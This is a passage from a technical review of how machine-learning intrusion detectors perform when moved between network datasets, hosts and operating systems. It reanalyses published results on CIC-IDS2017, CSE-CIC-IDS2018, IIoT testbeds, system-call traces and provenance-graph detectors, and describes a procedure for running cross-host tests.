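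The attack share can also make transfer look as if it works in only one direction. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained seven models on each of four datasets and tested them on all four. In one of their most striking results, Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest, scored an F1 of 0.948 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, another dataset of device traffic, but 0.049 with the datasets swapped. Attacks are 99.6% of the flows in BoT-IoT and 4.0% in UNSW-NB15, so flagging every flow would score 0.998 on BoT-IoT and 0.077 on UNSW-NB15. Both of the model's scores are below this baseline, and most of the difference between them comes from the target's attack share.

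Some asymmetry between the two directions remains when the shares are equal. In Atif and Ali's balanced test, XGBoost had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but 0.505, about chance, in reverse. However, they had picked the features based on the score in the first direction, which favoured that direction.

BoT-IoT also shows that the share of attacks in a recording may be very different from the share on a real network. Keeping the recorded share avoids adding another distortion, but recall and the false-positive rate are the numbers to use for other networks, because anyone can combine them with the attack share they expect at their own site to calculate precision.

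The normal traffic in the test has to come from the target network as well. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) tested detectors on attacks from other networks but took the normal traffic from the source network. The detectors missed most of the attacks, although one reached an F1 of 0.82 on botnet traffic without having trained on any. Their false-positive rates could not change, because the normal flows were the same as in the within-dataset test. This design measures how well a detector handles new attacks on a familiar network, but not how many false alarms unfamiliar normal traffic causes.

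### Four classifiers on the two CIC recordings

*On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) is the usual reference for the size of the drop. Its four datasets come from only two recordings, CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, although the paper describes them as coming from different networks. Each recording appears once with its original flows and once in a "LycoS" version, for which another program recomputed the flows from the raw packets and corrected known errors. The four classifiers were a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates the classes with a weighted sum of the features. The table gives each classifier's MCC on the recording it was not trained on, and the average AUROC of the four classifiers.

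| Source → target | LDA | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost | Mean MCC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.326 | 0.308 | 0.260 | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.721 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → CIC-IDS2017 | 0.393 | 0.355 | 0.444 | 0.418 | 0.402 | 0.744 |
| LycoS 2017 → LycoS 2018 | −0.153 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.593 |
| LycoS 2018 → LycoS 2017 | 0.604 | 0.012 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.351 | 0.752 |

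Within a dataset, the mean MCC was 0.946. Across datasets, Cantone and colleagues report a mean of 0.2935, but their 16 results average 0.274. LDA did worse than guessing when it moved from LycoS 2017 to LycoS 2018, with an MCC of −0.153, and the reported mean appears only if that result is counted as +0.153. Correcting the sign hardly changes the overall picture, but it lowers the mean for that direction from the reported 0.108 to 0.032.

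The mean AUROC fell less, from 0.99 within datasets to 0.70 across them. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an MCC of 0, so an AUROC of 0.70 is about 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while an MCC of 0.274 is 27% of the way. The detectors lost much of their ability to rank attacks above normal traffic, and even more of their ability to decide which records to flag.

XGBoost shows the difference most clearly. Trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it had an AUROC of 0.80 but an F1 of only 0.264. That F1 and its MCC of 0.357 are consistent with a detector that caught about 15% of the attacks and raised hardly any false alarms. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks. Changing the threshold would not have helped the decision tree much, because its AUROC averaged only 0.55 over the four directions.

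LDA was the weakest classifier when trained and tested on the same dataset, with a mean MCC of 0.82, but it had the highest mean AUROC, 0.79, when tested on a dataset it was not trained on.

Detectors should transfer easily between these two recordings, since the same institute made both with many of the same attack tools. The within-dataset scores came from random splits, so they are inflated, which makes the drop look larger. Cantone and colleagues also kept only 10 million of the 47 million normal flows in LycoS 2018, raising its attack share from about 7% to 27%. This probably raised the MCC of the detectors they tested on it, which would make the drop look smaller.

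They also trained separate models for each of twelve attack types that occur in both recordings. For seven of the types, mostly floods and password guessing, 40 of 112 combinations of classifier and direction had an MCC above 0.5. For the other five, which include all three web attacks, none did. These figures come from the best of three runs, so typical results would be lower. Detection could also transfer in only one direction. Models that learned FTP password guessing from CIC-IDS2017 recognised it in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but models trained and tested in the opposite direction scored below 0.01.

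### Anomaly detectors on the same recordings

An anomaly detector does not learn the source network's attacks, so it might be expected to transfer better to another network. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues tested this in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*, using CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained four models on 50,000 normal flows from one of these datasets. Principal component analysis (PCA) and the autoencoder, a neural network, both compress a record, rebuild it and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. The isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a record from the others, and the one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal records. Verkerken and colleagues still used labelled attacks from the source to choose each model's settings.

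| Model | AUROC within 2017 | AUROC within 2018 | 2017 → 2018 | 2018 → 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Isolation forest | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| One-class SVM | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The mean AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.65. Cantone and colleagues' classifiers averaged 0.73 on the original versions of the same two recordings, so learning only normal traffic gave no advantage here. The comparison is rough because Verkerken and colleagues removed duplicate flows, which changes the mix of attacks in the test.

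The one-class SVM had the best result in the transfer columns, 0.77, but it would be useless with the threshold from the 2018 data. At that threshold, it flagged 99.9% of the attacks in the 2017 test set and, judging by the precision and the size of the test set, 99.6% of the normal flows. Its F1 was still 0.848, because attacks made up 74% of the test set and flagging everything would score the same. The isolation forest trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data instead missed most attacks, flagging 36% of them and about 31% of the normal flows.

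Layeghy and Portmann concluded that anomaly detectors transfer better than supervised classifiers. In their tests, the classifiers' average F1 fell by 56 percentage points on another dataset, and the anomaly detectors' by 28. But they balanced the data for the anomaly detectors and left the classifiers' data as recorded, so the two falls start from different baselines. The anomaly detectors' F1 also had less room to fall, because it averaged only 0.70 within datasets, and flagging everything scores 0.67 on balanced data. Cantone and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Sičić and others, which tested two of the same methods on four datasets in a common flow format. The mean AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.61 for autoencoders and from 0.96 to 0.52 for PCA, and both did worse than chance on some pairs of datasets.

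### How much of the drop comes from the network

Most of these comparisons start from a within-dataset score on randomly split data, which is too high. Campos measured both held-out campaigns and transfer on the same two recordings, which separates the effect of new campaigns from the effect of a new network. The held-out figures below are the best of four model settings.

| Test data | Model | F1, campaigns held out | F1, trained on the other recording |
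|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 0.767 | 0.776 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 0.580 | 0.381 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 0.519 | 0.459 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.596 | 0.274 |

The random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 did no worse than the best model trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 without the test campaign. In the other direction, the random forest's score on CIC-IDS2017 fell by 0.54, from 0.997 on a random split to 0.459, but 0.48 of that drop appeared when campaigns were held out within CIC-IDS2017. Much of the apparent loss from changing networks therefore came from inflated within-dataset scores. XGBoost lost a lot in both directions, so the network still mattered.

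The random forest's result should not count as a success, however. Campos cut the normal flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 13.5 million to 2 million, which left attacks at 58% of the data, so flagging every flow as an attack would give an F1 of 0.73. The forest's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 11%. If attacks made up about 17% of flows, as in the original recording, its F1 would be about 0.62. The comparison with 0.767 still holds because both scores come from the same reduced data. On CIC-IDS2017, XGBoost's F1 of 0.274 is below the 0.33 from flagging every flow.

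Campos did not run a transfer test with the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, on which the models performed far better on new campaigns. A detector that does well on new campaigns has more performance to lose on a new network, so the drop there could be larger.

One set of Campos's results seems to contradict the rest. When XGBoost trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had to name the type of attack in CIC-IDS2017, its F1 was 0.813, three times its score for the simpler task of telling attacks from normal traffic. That F1 appears to be an average weighted by class size, and 80% of the flows are normal, so a model that always answered "normal" would score about 0.72. XGBoost's recall, averaged equally across the classes, was only 0.286.

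### Industrial networks with little in common

The two CIC recordings resemble each other, but networks of sensors and industrial controllers can differ much more. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested detectors across three such networks in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks (feed-forward, convolutional and LSTM) on Edge-IIoTset, a recording from a testbed. They then tested all four models on Gotham 2025, which covers 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed.

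The three datasets shared so few features that Hakim and colleagues built 16 yes-or-no inputs. Four mark the TCP flags, which open, acknowledge and close connections. Eight place the source and destination ports in broad ranges, and four give the protocol. The researchers fitted the scaling on Edge-IIoTset alone and did not retrain the models for the main test. On a random split of Edge-IIoTset, every model had an F1 of 0.97.

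The table shows the results on the other two networks at their natural attack shares, 10.6% in Gotham and 7.3% in WUSTL. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and attack share.

| Target | Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotham | Decision tree | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Gotham | Feed-forward network | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.253 | 0.192 |
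| Gotham | Convolutional network | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Gotham | LSTM | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.275 | 0.192 |
| WUSTL | Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| WUSTL | Feed-forward network | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.136 |
| WUSTL | Convolutional network | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.102 | 0.136 |
| WUSTL | LSTM | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.093 | 0.136 |

On WUSTL, the decision tree has the highest F1 of the four detectors, but it flags nearly all the normal traffic. The neural networks do worse than random guessing, because they flag normal records more often than attacks. On Gotham, two of the four can partly tell attacks from normal traffic, but each flags at least a third of the normal records.

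Differences in record format may explain part of the failure on WUSTL. Edge-IIoTset and Gotham describe single packets, while WUSTL describes whole flows and has no TCP flags. Hakim and colleagues filled the four missing inputs with zeros, so every WUSTL flow has the same flag values as a packet with no flags set, which ordinary TCP connections almost never send. They acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from other differences between the networks. Removing the flags from all three datasets and retraining would have done so.

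Hakim and colleagues also tested on samples that they describe as class-balanced, and concluded that balanced testing can reverse which network looks harder. The published scores do not fit balanced samples. If *A* is accuracy, *P* precision and *R* recall, the wrong decisions are the missed attacks, *p*(1 − *R*), plus the false alarms, *pR*(1/*P* − 1). Together they make up 1 − *A* of the records, so

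*p* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*)

For the decision tree on the "balanced" WUSTL sample, *A* and *P* are both 0.363 and *R* is 0.976, which gives *p* = 0.637 / 1.737, or 36.7%. The results for the other three models give the same share to within 0.1 percentage points. The same calculation for the "balanced" Gotham sample gives about 10.2%, close to its natural share.

The Gotham comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of balancing the classes. On WUSTL, the decision tree's F1 fell from 0.530 to 0.134 as the attack share went from 37% to 7%, while its recall stayed at 0.98. The F1 of a detector that flags everything would have fallen from 0.537 to 0.136. A high attack share does inflate F1, and the ranking of the two networks did reverse, but a sample with one attack in ten and another with more than one in three cannot show what would happen with equal classes.

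A cross-dataset result from one training run of a neural network can also mislead, because it may be partly luck. Hakim and colleagues retrained each model with five random seeds, which change details such as the starting weights, and tested every version on the "balanced" Gotham sample. The convolutional network's mean F1 was 0.277 with a standard deviation of 0.106, although its scores within Edge-IIoTset varied little. The other three models had standard deviations of about 0.02 or less.

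Other tests have found smaller drops. *Cross-Dataset Temporal and Semantic Generalization of Intrusion Detection Models* (Elangovan, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on four datasets recorded between 2017 and 2024, including office networks and connected devices. Macro-F1 was 0.84 to 0.96 within datasets and 0.69 to 0.78 on a different kind of network. Up to 30% of normal traffic still raised an alarm, which is far too much for a network where attacks are rare.

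## Measuring the drop on another host or operating system

A detector trained on one network can at least process flow records from another, because both contain durations, packet counts and byte counts. Records from two computers may have less in common. The same system call can have a different number, the same program can sit at a different path, and the logging software on one operating system records kinds of event that another doesn't have. Part of the drop on a new host comes from these differences in notation, and the rest from differences in what the machine and its users do.

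### One program, two numbering schemes

The notation problem is easiest to see in the short-window method from the 1990s because the method is so simple. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built a separate database of normal behaviour for each program they watched. They slid a window along every normal trace and recorded which calls followed each call at each distance up to *k*. To check a new trace, they counted the pairs missing from the database and divided by the largest number possible, *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) for a trace of *L* calls. In their worked example, the trace has eight calls and *k* is 3, so 18 mismatches are possible. Replacing one call in the middle with another produces four, or 22%.

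Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, stored exact runs of ten system calls. They scored each new run by the number of positions in which it differed from the nearest stored run, so a run that matched a stored one scored 0.

Both versions use only the order of the calls. Suppose a small program prints a file on an older 32-bit Linux machine and on a newer 64-bit one. It opens the file, gets its size, reads and writes two blocks, closes the file and exits.

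| Step | Call on 32-bit x86 | Number | Call on 64-bit x86 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | open | 5 | openat | 257 |
| Ask for its size | fstat64 | 197 | fstat | 5 |
| Read a block | read | 3 | read | 0 |
| Write a block | write | 4 | write | 1 |
| Close the file | close | 6 | close | 3 |
| Exit | exit_group | 252 | exit_group | 231 |

A detector that learns runs of three from the 32-bit numbers stores 5-197-3, 197-3-4, 3-4-3, 4-3-4, 3-4-6 and 4-6-252. On the 64-bit machine, the same program produces 257-5-0, 5-0-1, 0-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-3 and 1-3-231. None of these is in the database, so the detector flags every run of three, even though the program is harmless. It can also accept a sequence of calls that was not in its training data. A 64-bit program that closes one file and then looks up the details of two others, using *close*, *stat* and *lstat*, produces 3-4-6, which the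 detector accepts because on the 32-bit machine it meant *read*, *write*, *close*.

Translating the system call numbers into names before training fixes four of the six runs. The other two still fail because the newer machine uses *openat* and *fstat* where the older one used *open* and *fstat64*. Somebody has to decide that each pair counts as one call, and do the same for every other variant.

Even a small remaining mismatch matters because attacks themselves cause few mismatches. With windows of six calls, the successful attacks that Forrest and colleagues ran against sendmail, a Unix mail program, produced between 0.3% and 4.2% mismatches. Ordinary programs such as *ls* and *ftp* produced 5% to 32% when checked against the sendmail database. A change of platform that caused mismatches in a tenth of the pairs would produce more of them than any of those attacks did.

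Some detectors depend even more closely on the call numbers. *Host-based anomaly detection using Eigentraces feature extraction and one-class classification* (Aghaei and Serpen, 2019) cuts the traces of ADFA-LD into stretches of 76 calls and feeds the call numbers to principal component analysis as if they were quantities. Such a model treats *close* (6) as almost the same as *open* (5) and very far from *exit_group* (252), only because of the order in which developers added the calls to Linux. The paper cites earlier detectors with 99.9% accuracy on ADFA-LD, but all of the dataset's traces come from one machine, so a test within it cannot expose this dependence.

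### One program at two universities

Translation cannot remove differences in how people use a program. Hofmeyr and colleagues traced lpr, the Unix printing command, on the same operating system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of New Mexico (UNM). They followed 77 hosts at MIT for two weeks, collecting 2,766 print jobs, and one host at UNM. The MIT database held 876 distinct sequences of ten system calls, and the UNM database held 569. In a comparison using shorter sequences, the databases shared only 141, which was 40% of the UNM database and 29% of the MIT one.

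Most of the distinct runs at one site were therefore unknown at the other. A much smaller share of a day's printing would probably look unfamiliar, because a few common runs make up most of the activity. The paper does not report checking one site's normal jobs against the other's database, which would have measured that share.

The detector caught the attack with either site's database. The attack, which abuses lpr to overwrite someone else's file, produced 17 distinct anomalous runs against the MIT database and 16 against the UNM one, and all 16 were among the 17. False alarms were a bigger problem, even within one site. After training on 700 MIT jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. One cause was a job sent from a separately administered machine with a very different configuration. The rate is optimistic because the researchers set the threshold just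 low enough to catch the single attack they had.

Forrest and colleagues expected databases to differ in this way. They described each one as specific to an architecture, software version, configuration and pattern of use, and they rebuilt the sendmail database for every operating-system version and configuration they tried. They also saw an advantage in the differences, because an attack that the database at one site misses may still raise an alarm at another. This is a reason to train a detector on each host rather than move a trained one between hosts.

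### Paths, program names and loggers

Provenance graphs contain more text than system-call traces, and the text varies more between systems. The Python interpreter, for example, is usually in /usr/bin on Ubuntu, in /usr/local/bin on FreeBSD and somewhere under the C: drive on Windows. On DARPA's E3 recordings, Guerra and colleagues found that their crude list of known names and paths matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures, so names can provide much of the information needed for detection. A detector that relies on them has little usable information on a system where the names are different.

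Many detectors convert each path or command line into a list of numbers with a text model trained on the source system. Buchta, Kleiner and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, point out that these text models handle words missing from their training data poorly. Developers then either train the text model on the test data, which is leakage, or replace unknown words with zeros. On another operating system, zeros would make most paths look alike. GRASP learns to predict which program a process is running from the files, processes and addresses around it, and treats a wrong prediction as an anomaly. It can predict only programs in its training data, so if trained on Linux it would be wrong about nearly every Windows process.

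Unfamiliar text also causes false alarms on a single host. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran several detectors on E3 and found that two, Magic and Nodlink, each raised more than 90,000 false alarms on the THEIA host. A new path was often enough to give a harmless file a high score.

The logging software can also differ between systems. Xiao and colleagues used ETW, the event-tracing system built into Windows, on Windows machines and a modified audit logger on Linux ones. Their graphs have nodes for registry keys, the entries in the Windows settings database, which have no counterpart on Linux. Even with a single log, somebody has to decide which records describe the same object. DARPA's datasets include an identifier for each object, but other logs may not. Xiao and colleagues' Windows recording had 24,623 nodes when they gave each combination of address and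 port its own node, but 4,463 when they used only the destination address. Across the rules they tried for grouping records into objects, Magic's AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 on the same activity from the same host.

### Five detectors moved between Windows and Linux

The same study is a rare direct test of how well detectors transfer between hosts. It covers five anomaly detectors that use provenance graphs. Magic summarises each node's surroundings with a neural network and scores the node by its distance from normal ones. Flash learns to predict the type of each node, and Orthrus and Kairos learn to predict the type of each arrow. Nodlink scores processes and relies heavily on text such as command lines. Xiao and colleagues kept the published settings and thresholds and averaged the results of ten runs. Kairos normally raises alarms on stretches of the graph, so they adapted it to flag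 single nodes.

They set up two sandboxes (isolated test machines), one with Windows and one with Linux. The training data from each contained only normal startup activity. They then attacked each sandbox with malware that installed a backdoor. To test transfer between hosts, they trained the detectors on a real user's Windows computer and tested them on the Windows sandbox. To test transfer between operating systems, they trained the detectors on each sandbox and tested them on the other. The table gives the AUROC, with the training system before the arrow and the test system after it.

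| Detector | Windows → Windows | Real user's Windows → Windows | Linux → Windows | Linux → Linux | Windows → Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Flash | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Orthrus | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Kairos | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Nodlink | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 0.867 | 0.599 | 0.486 | 0.506 | 0.642 |

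On the Windows sandbox, the mean AUROC fell by 26.8 percentage points when the training data came from the real user's computer, and by 38.0 points when it came from the Linux sandbox. The paper reports these drops as 26.77% and 38.03%, but they are differences in percentage points. The relative drops are 31% and 44%.

The detectors trained on Linux were no better than chance on Windows. Magic flagged 93% of the attack nodes but also 99% of the normal ones. Orthrus raised four alarms, all false. Flash flagged normal nodes more often than attack nodes. Nodlink was the exception in the test with the real user's data, where its AUROC rose slightly. At its threshold it caught 65% of the attack processes, but only about 3% of its alarms were real.

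The mean rose in the opposite direction. On the Linux sandbox, detectors trained on Linux averaged 0.506 and detectors trained on Windows averaged 0.642. If both directions count equally, changing the operating system lowered the mean by 12 points, far less than the 38 in the paper's summary.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise to more varied training data. The Linux recording consisted mostly of processes starting and stopping, while the Windows one covered a better mix of activity and so gave a fuller picture of normal behaviour. This is plausible, but they explain the drop between the two Windows hosts in nearly the opposite way. The real user's computer had more kinds of activity than the sandbox, including downloads and network connections, and they say this made the attack harder to spot because the attacker did the same things. Both effects could be real, since varied training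 data makes harmless activity look more familiar, and some attacks too. Separating them would take an experiment that adds normal activity to the training data step by step and measures recall and false alarms on a fixed test. In the study, Magic did better when attack nodes lay much further from the training data than normal nodes did, which fits either explanation.

Much of the rise on Linux may also be a return toward chance. Orthrus and Kairos had AUROCs of 0.19 and 0.29 when trained on Linux, so random scores would have done better. Without these two, the mean rises from 0.68 to 0.73, because gains for Flash and Magic outweigh a large loss for Nodlink.

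Flash scored 0.93 on Linux, but at the published threshold it flagged only about two of the 842 attack nodes.

Some of the published counts for Kairos are inconsistent. For most of the other detectors, true negatives and false positives on the Linux sandbox sum to 988, the number of normal nodes. For Kairos trained on Windows, the published counts are 988 true negatives and 963 false positives. The true-negative column seems to hold the total number of normal nodes. If so, Kairos wrongly flagged 97% of them, about twice the published false-positive rate of 49%. For Kairos trained on Linux and tested on Windows, the same correction raises the rate from 47% to 89%.

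The experiment is also small. Each sandbox had one attack, and the real-user data came from one computer. The attack accounts for 46% of the nodes in the Linux test but 0.2% in the Windows test, so the Linux sandbox hardly resembles a working server. All the data came from a single organisation, which has not released it. A different attack or user could easily change the size of each drop, but chance is unlikely to explain why all five detectors failed to transfer from Linux to Windows.

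### Two real attacks

Xiao and colleagues also tested the detectors on two attacks against customers of Tencent's security services. In the main tests, the training and test data came from the same machine, so those scores measure how well the detectors did without a change of host.

In the first attack, the attackers broke into more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. They got in through weak passwords on PostgreSQL, a database program, and used it to run commands. They downloaded malware over the Tor network, disguised it as part of the database, scheduled it to restart and then ran further code in memory. They hid their commands with Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The researchers picked one compromised machine at random, trained on data from the four days before the attack and tested on data from the attack's first day.

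In the second attack, the intruder was already stealing information from a Windows machine before anyone installed a detector, so the four days of training data contained the attack as well as normal activity. For comparison, the researchers also trained the detectors on clean data from the Windows sandbox.

| Detector | Mining, trained on the same host | Information theft, trained on the same host | Information theft, trained on the sandbox |
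|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Flash | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Orthrus | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Kairos | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Nodlink | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.611 | 0.574 | 0.533 |

Four of the five detectors were close to chance on both attacks. Nodlink did better on the mining attack because its text features picked up the encoded commands, which were very different from the machine's usual ones. It caught 86% of the attack processes but raised 39,830 false alarms in a day.

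Counting nodes exaggerates the detectors' differences in recall, because a malicious program that runs a thousand times creates a thousand process nodes. Nodlink flagged 27,329 attack nodes, but they came from only 112 distinct programs, files and addresses. Flash flagged 113 attack nodes, all distinct, so it found as many distinct attack objects despite a node-level recall of 0.4%. Nodlink still raised far fewer false alarms, flagging 321 distinct harmless objects against 8,368 for Flash. Kairos can't be compared on recall, because its results count 210,408 attack nodes, while those for Magic, Flash and Orthrus each count 31,729.

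The information theft attack is the study's only test of moving a detector from a sandbox to a real machine. When Nodlink was trained on the victim's own contaminated records, it found 11.4 of the 12 attack processes on average, with 1,543 false alarms. Xiao and colleagues think it still detected the attack because the attacker's activity was a small minority of the training data. When it was trained on clean records from the sandbox, it flagged 73% of the attack processes and 75% of the normal ones. Nodlink was the only detector that worked, and it did much better with four days of contaminated data from the right host than with clean data from another. This is a single example with only 12 attack processes, and an attacker who was more active during training might have been harder to detect.

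Real hosts also produce far more unfamiliar activity than the public datasets do, but this caused only some of the false alarms on the customer's machine whose normal activity changed daily. About half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash came from activity that had appeared in training but was rare, such as more than 2,000 scripts that svchost.exe, a standard Windows process, ran to collect hardware information. Others came from new behaviour, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. Most of Nodlink's false alarms came from changed file names, commands and addresses. A detector moved to another host is likely to face all of these at once.

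### Tests of system-call detectors

Very few published studies train a system-call detector on one operating system and test it on another without retraining. Enough data exists for such a test. *Developing Cross-Domain Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (Ajayi, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2022) lists six public collections recorded on Solaris, SunOS, Linux and Windows. But they differ in which calls exist and how the traces describe them, so most researchers compare methods by retraining them on each collection.

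*A Semantic Approach to Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, which produced ADFA-LD, claims high portability between versions of an operating system. This is easier than moving from Linux to Windows, because versions of one system share most of their calls. In *Developing a high-accuracy cross platform Host-Based Intrusion Detection System*, Creech had to develop a new theory before detectors designed for Linux system calls would work on Windows at all, and he recorded a new dataset to test the result. He transferred a method to Windows rather than a trained detector.

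Other studies stay within one operating system and allow some retraining. In *DAHID*, Ajayi and Gangopadhyay (2021) trained a neural network on the Windows traces in ADFA-WD and applied it to an addendum of stealthier attacks. They report that AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.91 when they retrained the network on 20% of the addendum. The experiment mainly tests detection of new attacks, since both sets come from Windows.

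Their later study used LID-DS, a Linux dataset of scenarios, each built around a different weakness in a program. They measured how similar the scenarios were before choosing one to learn from. Two attacks on web software written in Ruby had a similarity of 1.000, while one of them and an attack on the Nginx web server had a similarity of 0.037. So by this measure, programs on the same operating system can have almost nothing in common. For a password-guessing scenario, also learning from another scenario raised F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, from 0.80 to 0.87. The model still trained on records from the target scenario, so the gain doesn't show how well it would do without them.

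*NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sworna, Mousavi and Babar, 2022) reviews detectors that borrow methods from language processing. It finds that the most used public datasets are usually outdated and lack varied attacks. It recommends that developers train and validate on their own organisation's data before deployment, which still makes sense given how little direct evidence there is.

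### Running a cross-host test

The rules for a cross-dataset test on network flows apply here too, including making every choice using only the source and testing in both directions. A cross-host test also needs two hosts, a few days of normal activity from each, and an attack that is safe to run on both.

1. Record both hosts with the same logger and settings. Use one rule for deciding which records describe the same file, process or address.
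2. Translate call numbers into names, merge variants such as *open* and *openat*, and replace user names and version numbers in paths with placeholders.
3. Before training, count how many of the target's program names, paths and short runs of calls never occur on the source. If most are missing, an anomaly detector will probably flag most of the target's normal activity.
4. Score the target's normal days with the detector trained on the source. This gives the false-positive rate and needs no attack, although someone should check that the days really were normal.
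5. Run the same attack on both hosts. For each host, compare a detector trained on that host's own records with one trained on the other's, so that the test stays the same and only the training data changes.
6. Count distinct programs as well as nodes when reporting recall and false alarms.

If the source and target hosts run different operating systems, testing on another host with the source's operating system can help explain the drop. A large drop there would suggest that differences in users and their software are responsible, because the operating system is the same.

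## Finding out what the detector learned

A transfer test measures how much worse a detector does on another system, but a drop can have several causes. The detector may have learned a shortcut, or the training data may contain wrong labels and badly built flow records. The attacks may also be so alike that a single cue finds nearly all of them. The checks below help distinguish these causes. Most need only the training data and one other dataset for comparison.

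### Train on one or two features

The quickest check is to train a small model on one feature at a time and see how well it does. Cantone and colleagues ran a variant of this check on the two CIC recordings and their LycoS versions. They ranked the features by minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which first picks the feature that carries the most information about the label, then keeps adding the feature that contributes most beyond those already chosen. They then trained their four classifiers on the top 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 features.

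With a single feature, the mean within-dataset MCC was 0.697 and the mean accuracy was 91.2%. Labeling everything "normal" would have given an accuracy of 73% to 83% on these datasets. With four features or fewer, 34 of 64 within-dataset runs had an MCC above 0.85. Averaged over all feature counts, MCC fell from 0.84 within datasets to 0.15 when the detector was tested on the other recording.

A single feature can score highly without being a shortcut, because a flood of requests really does have unusual packet sizes, so it helps to check which feature scored highest. In CIC-IDS2017 it was the spread of packet sizes in the replies, and in LycoS 2017 the spread of all packet sizes. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018 it was the smallest segment size the sender used. In LycoS 2018, built from the same traffic, it was the sender's initial TCP window, the amount of data the sender offers to accept when a connection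 opens. That number depends mostly on the sender's operating system and settings. If the attacking machines ran a different system from the ordinary clients, it would separate the two groups whatever they were doing. *Characterizing the Impact of Data-Damaged Models on Generalization Strength in Intrusion Detection* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2023) lists the timestamp, the initial window and the destination port as the three most discriminative features of CIC-IDS2017, though none of them describes what an attack does.

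The next step is to count how many attack records are distinct. LycoS 2018 has 105,550 flows from Slowhttptest, a tool that ties up web servers, but only 56 are distinct when all features are compared, so each appears nearly 1,900 times on average. In the same dataset, all 289,328 web flows from LOIC, a flooding tool, have an average packet length of 140.571429 bytes, which is 984 bytes divided by seven packets. In LycoS 2017, LOIC's flows have 11 different average packet lengths. Cantone and colleagues conclude that the experimenters configured the tool differently each time. A detector that relies on one of these values is therefore recognizing a particular configuration of the tool.

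Uniform attacks are a plausible cause of poor transfer, but the evidence is mixed. Slowloris was the only attack whose flows looked similar in both LycoS datasets. Its scores fell by 39% when models were tested on the dataset they weren't trained on, compared with an average of 84% for the other attacks. If uniform training examples were the whole problem, models trained on varied attacks should recognise uniform ones better than models trained on uniform attacks recognise varied ones. But for LOIC, models trained on the uniform 2018 flows were nearly perfect on the varied 2017 flows, while models trained on the 2017 flows scored close to zero on the 2018 flows.

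### Rank the features and compare them across datasets

When a model uses many features, ranking them by importance is a better starting point. One common method, SHAP, splits the difference between each prediction and the model's average output among the features. Averaging the absolute values of a feature's shares over many records gives its importance.

Hakim and colleagues applied SHAP to 200 test records from Edge-IIoTset, the industrial testbed recording on which they trained their detectors. Earlier work had found that exact port numbers can identify the attacks in a dataset. To prevent this shortcut, they had already replaced each port with one of four categories: none, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and 49152 or above. On held-out data from the same recording, the decision tree and the LSTM had done much better than the two other neural networks when given exact ports, but all four models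 scored similarly when given the categories.

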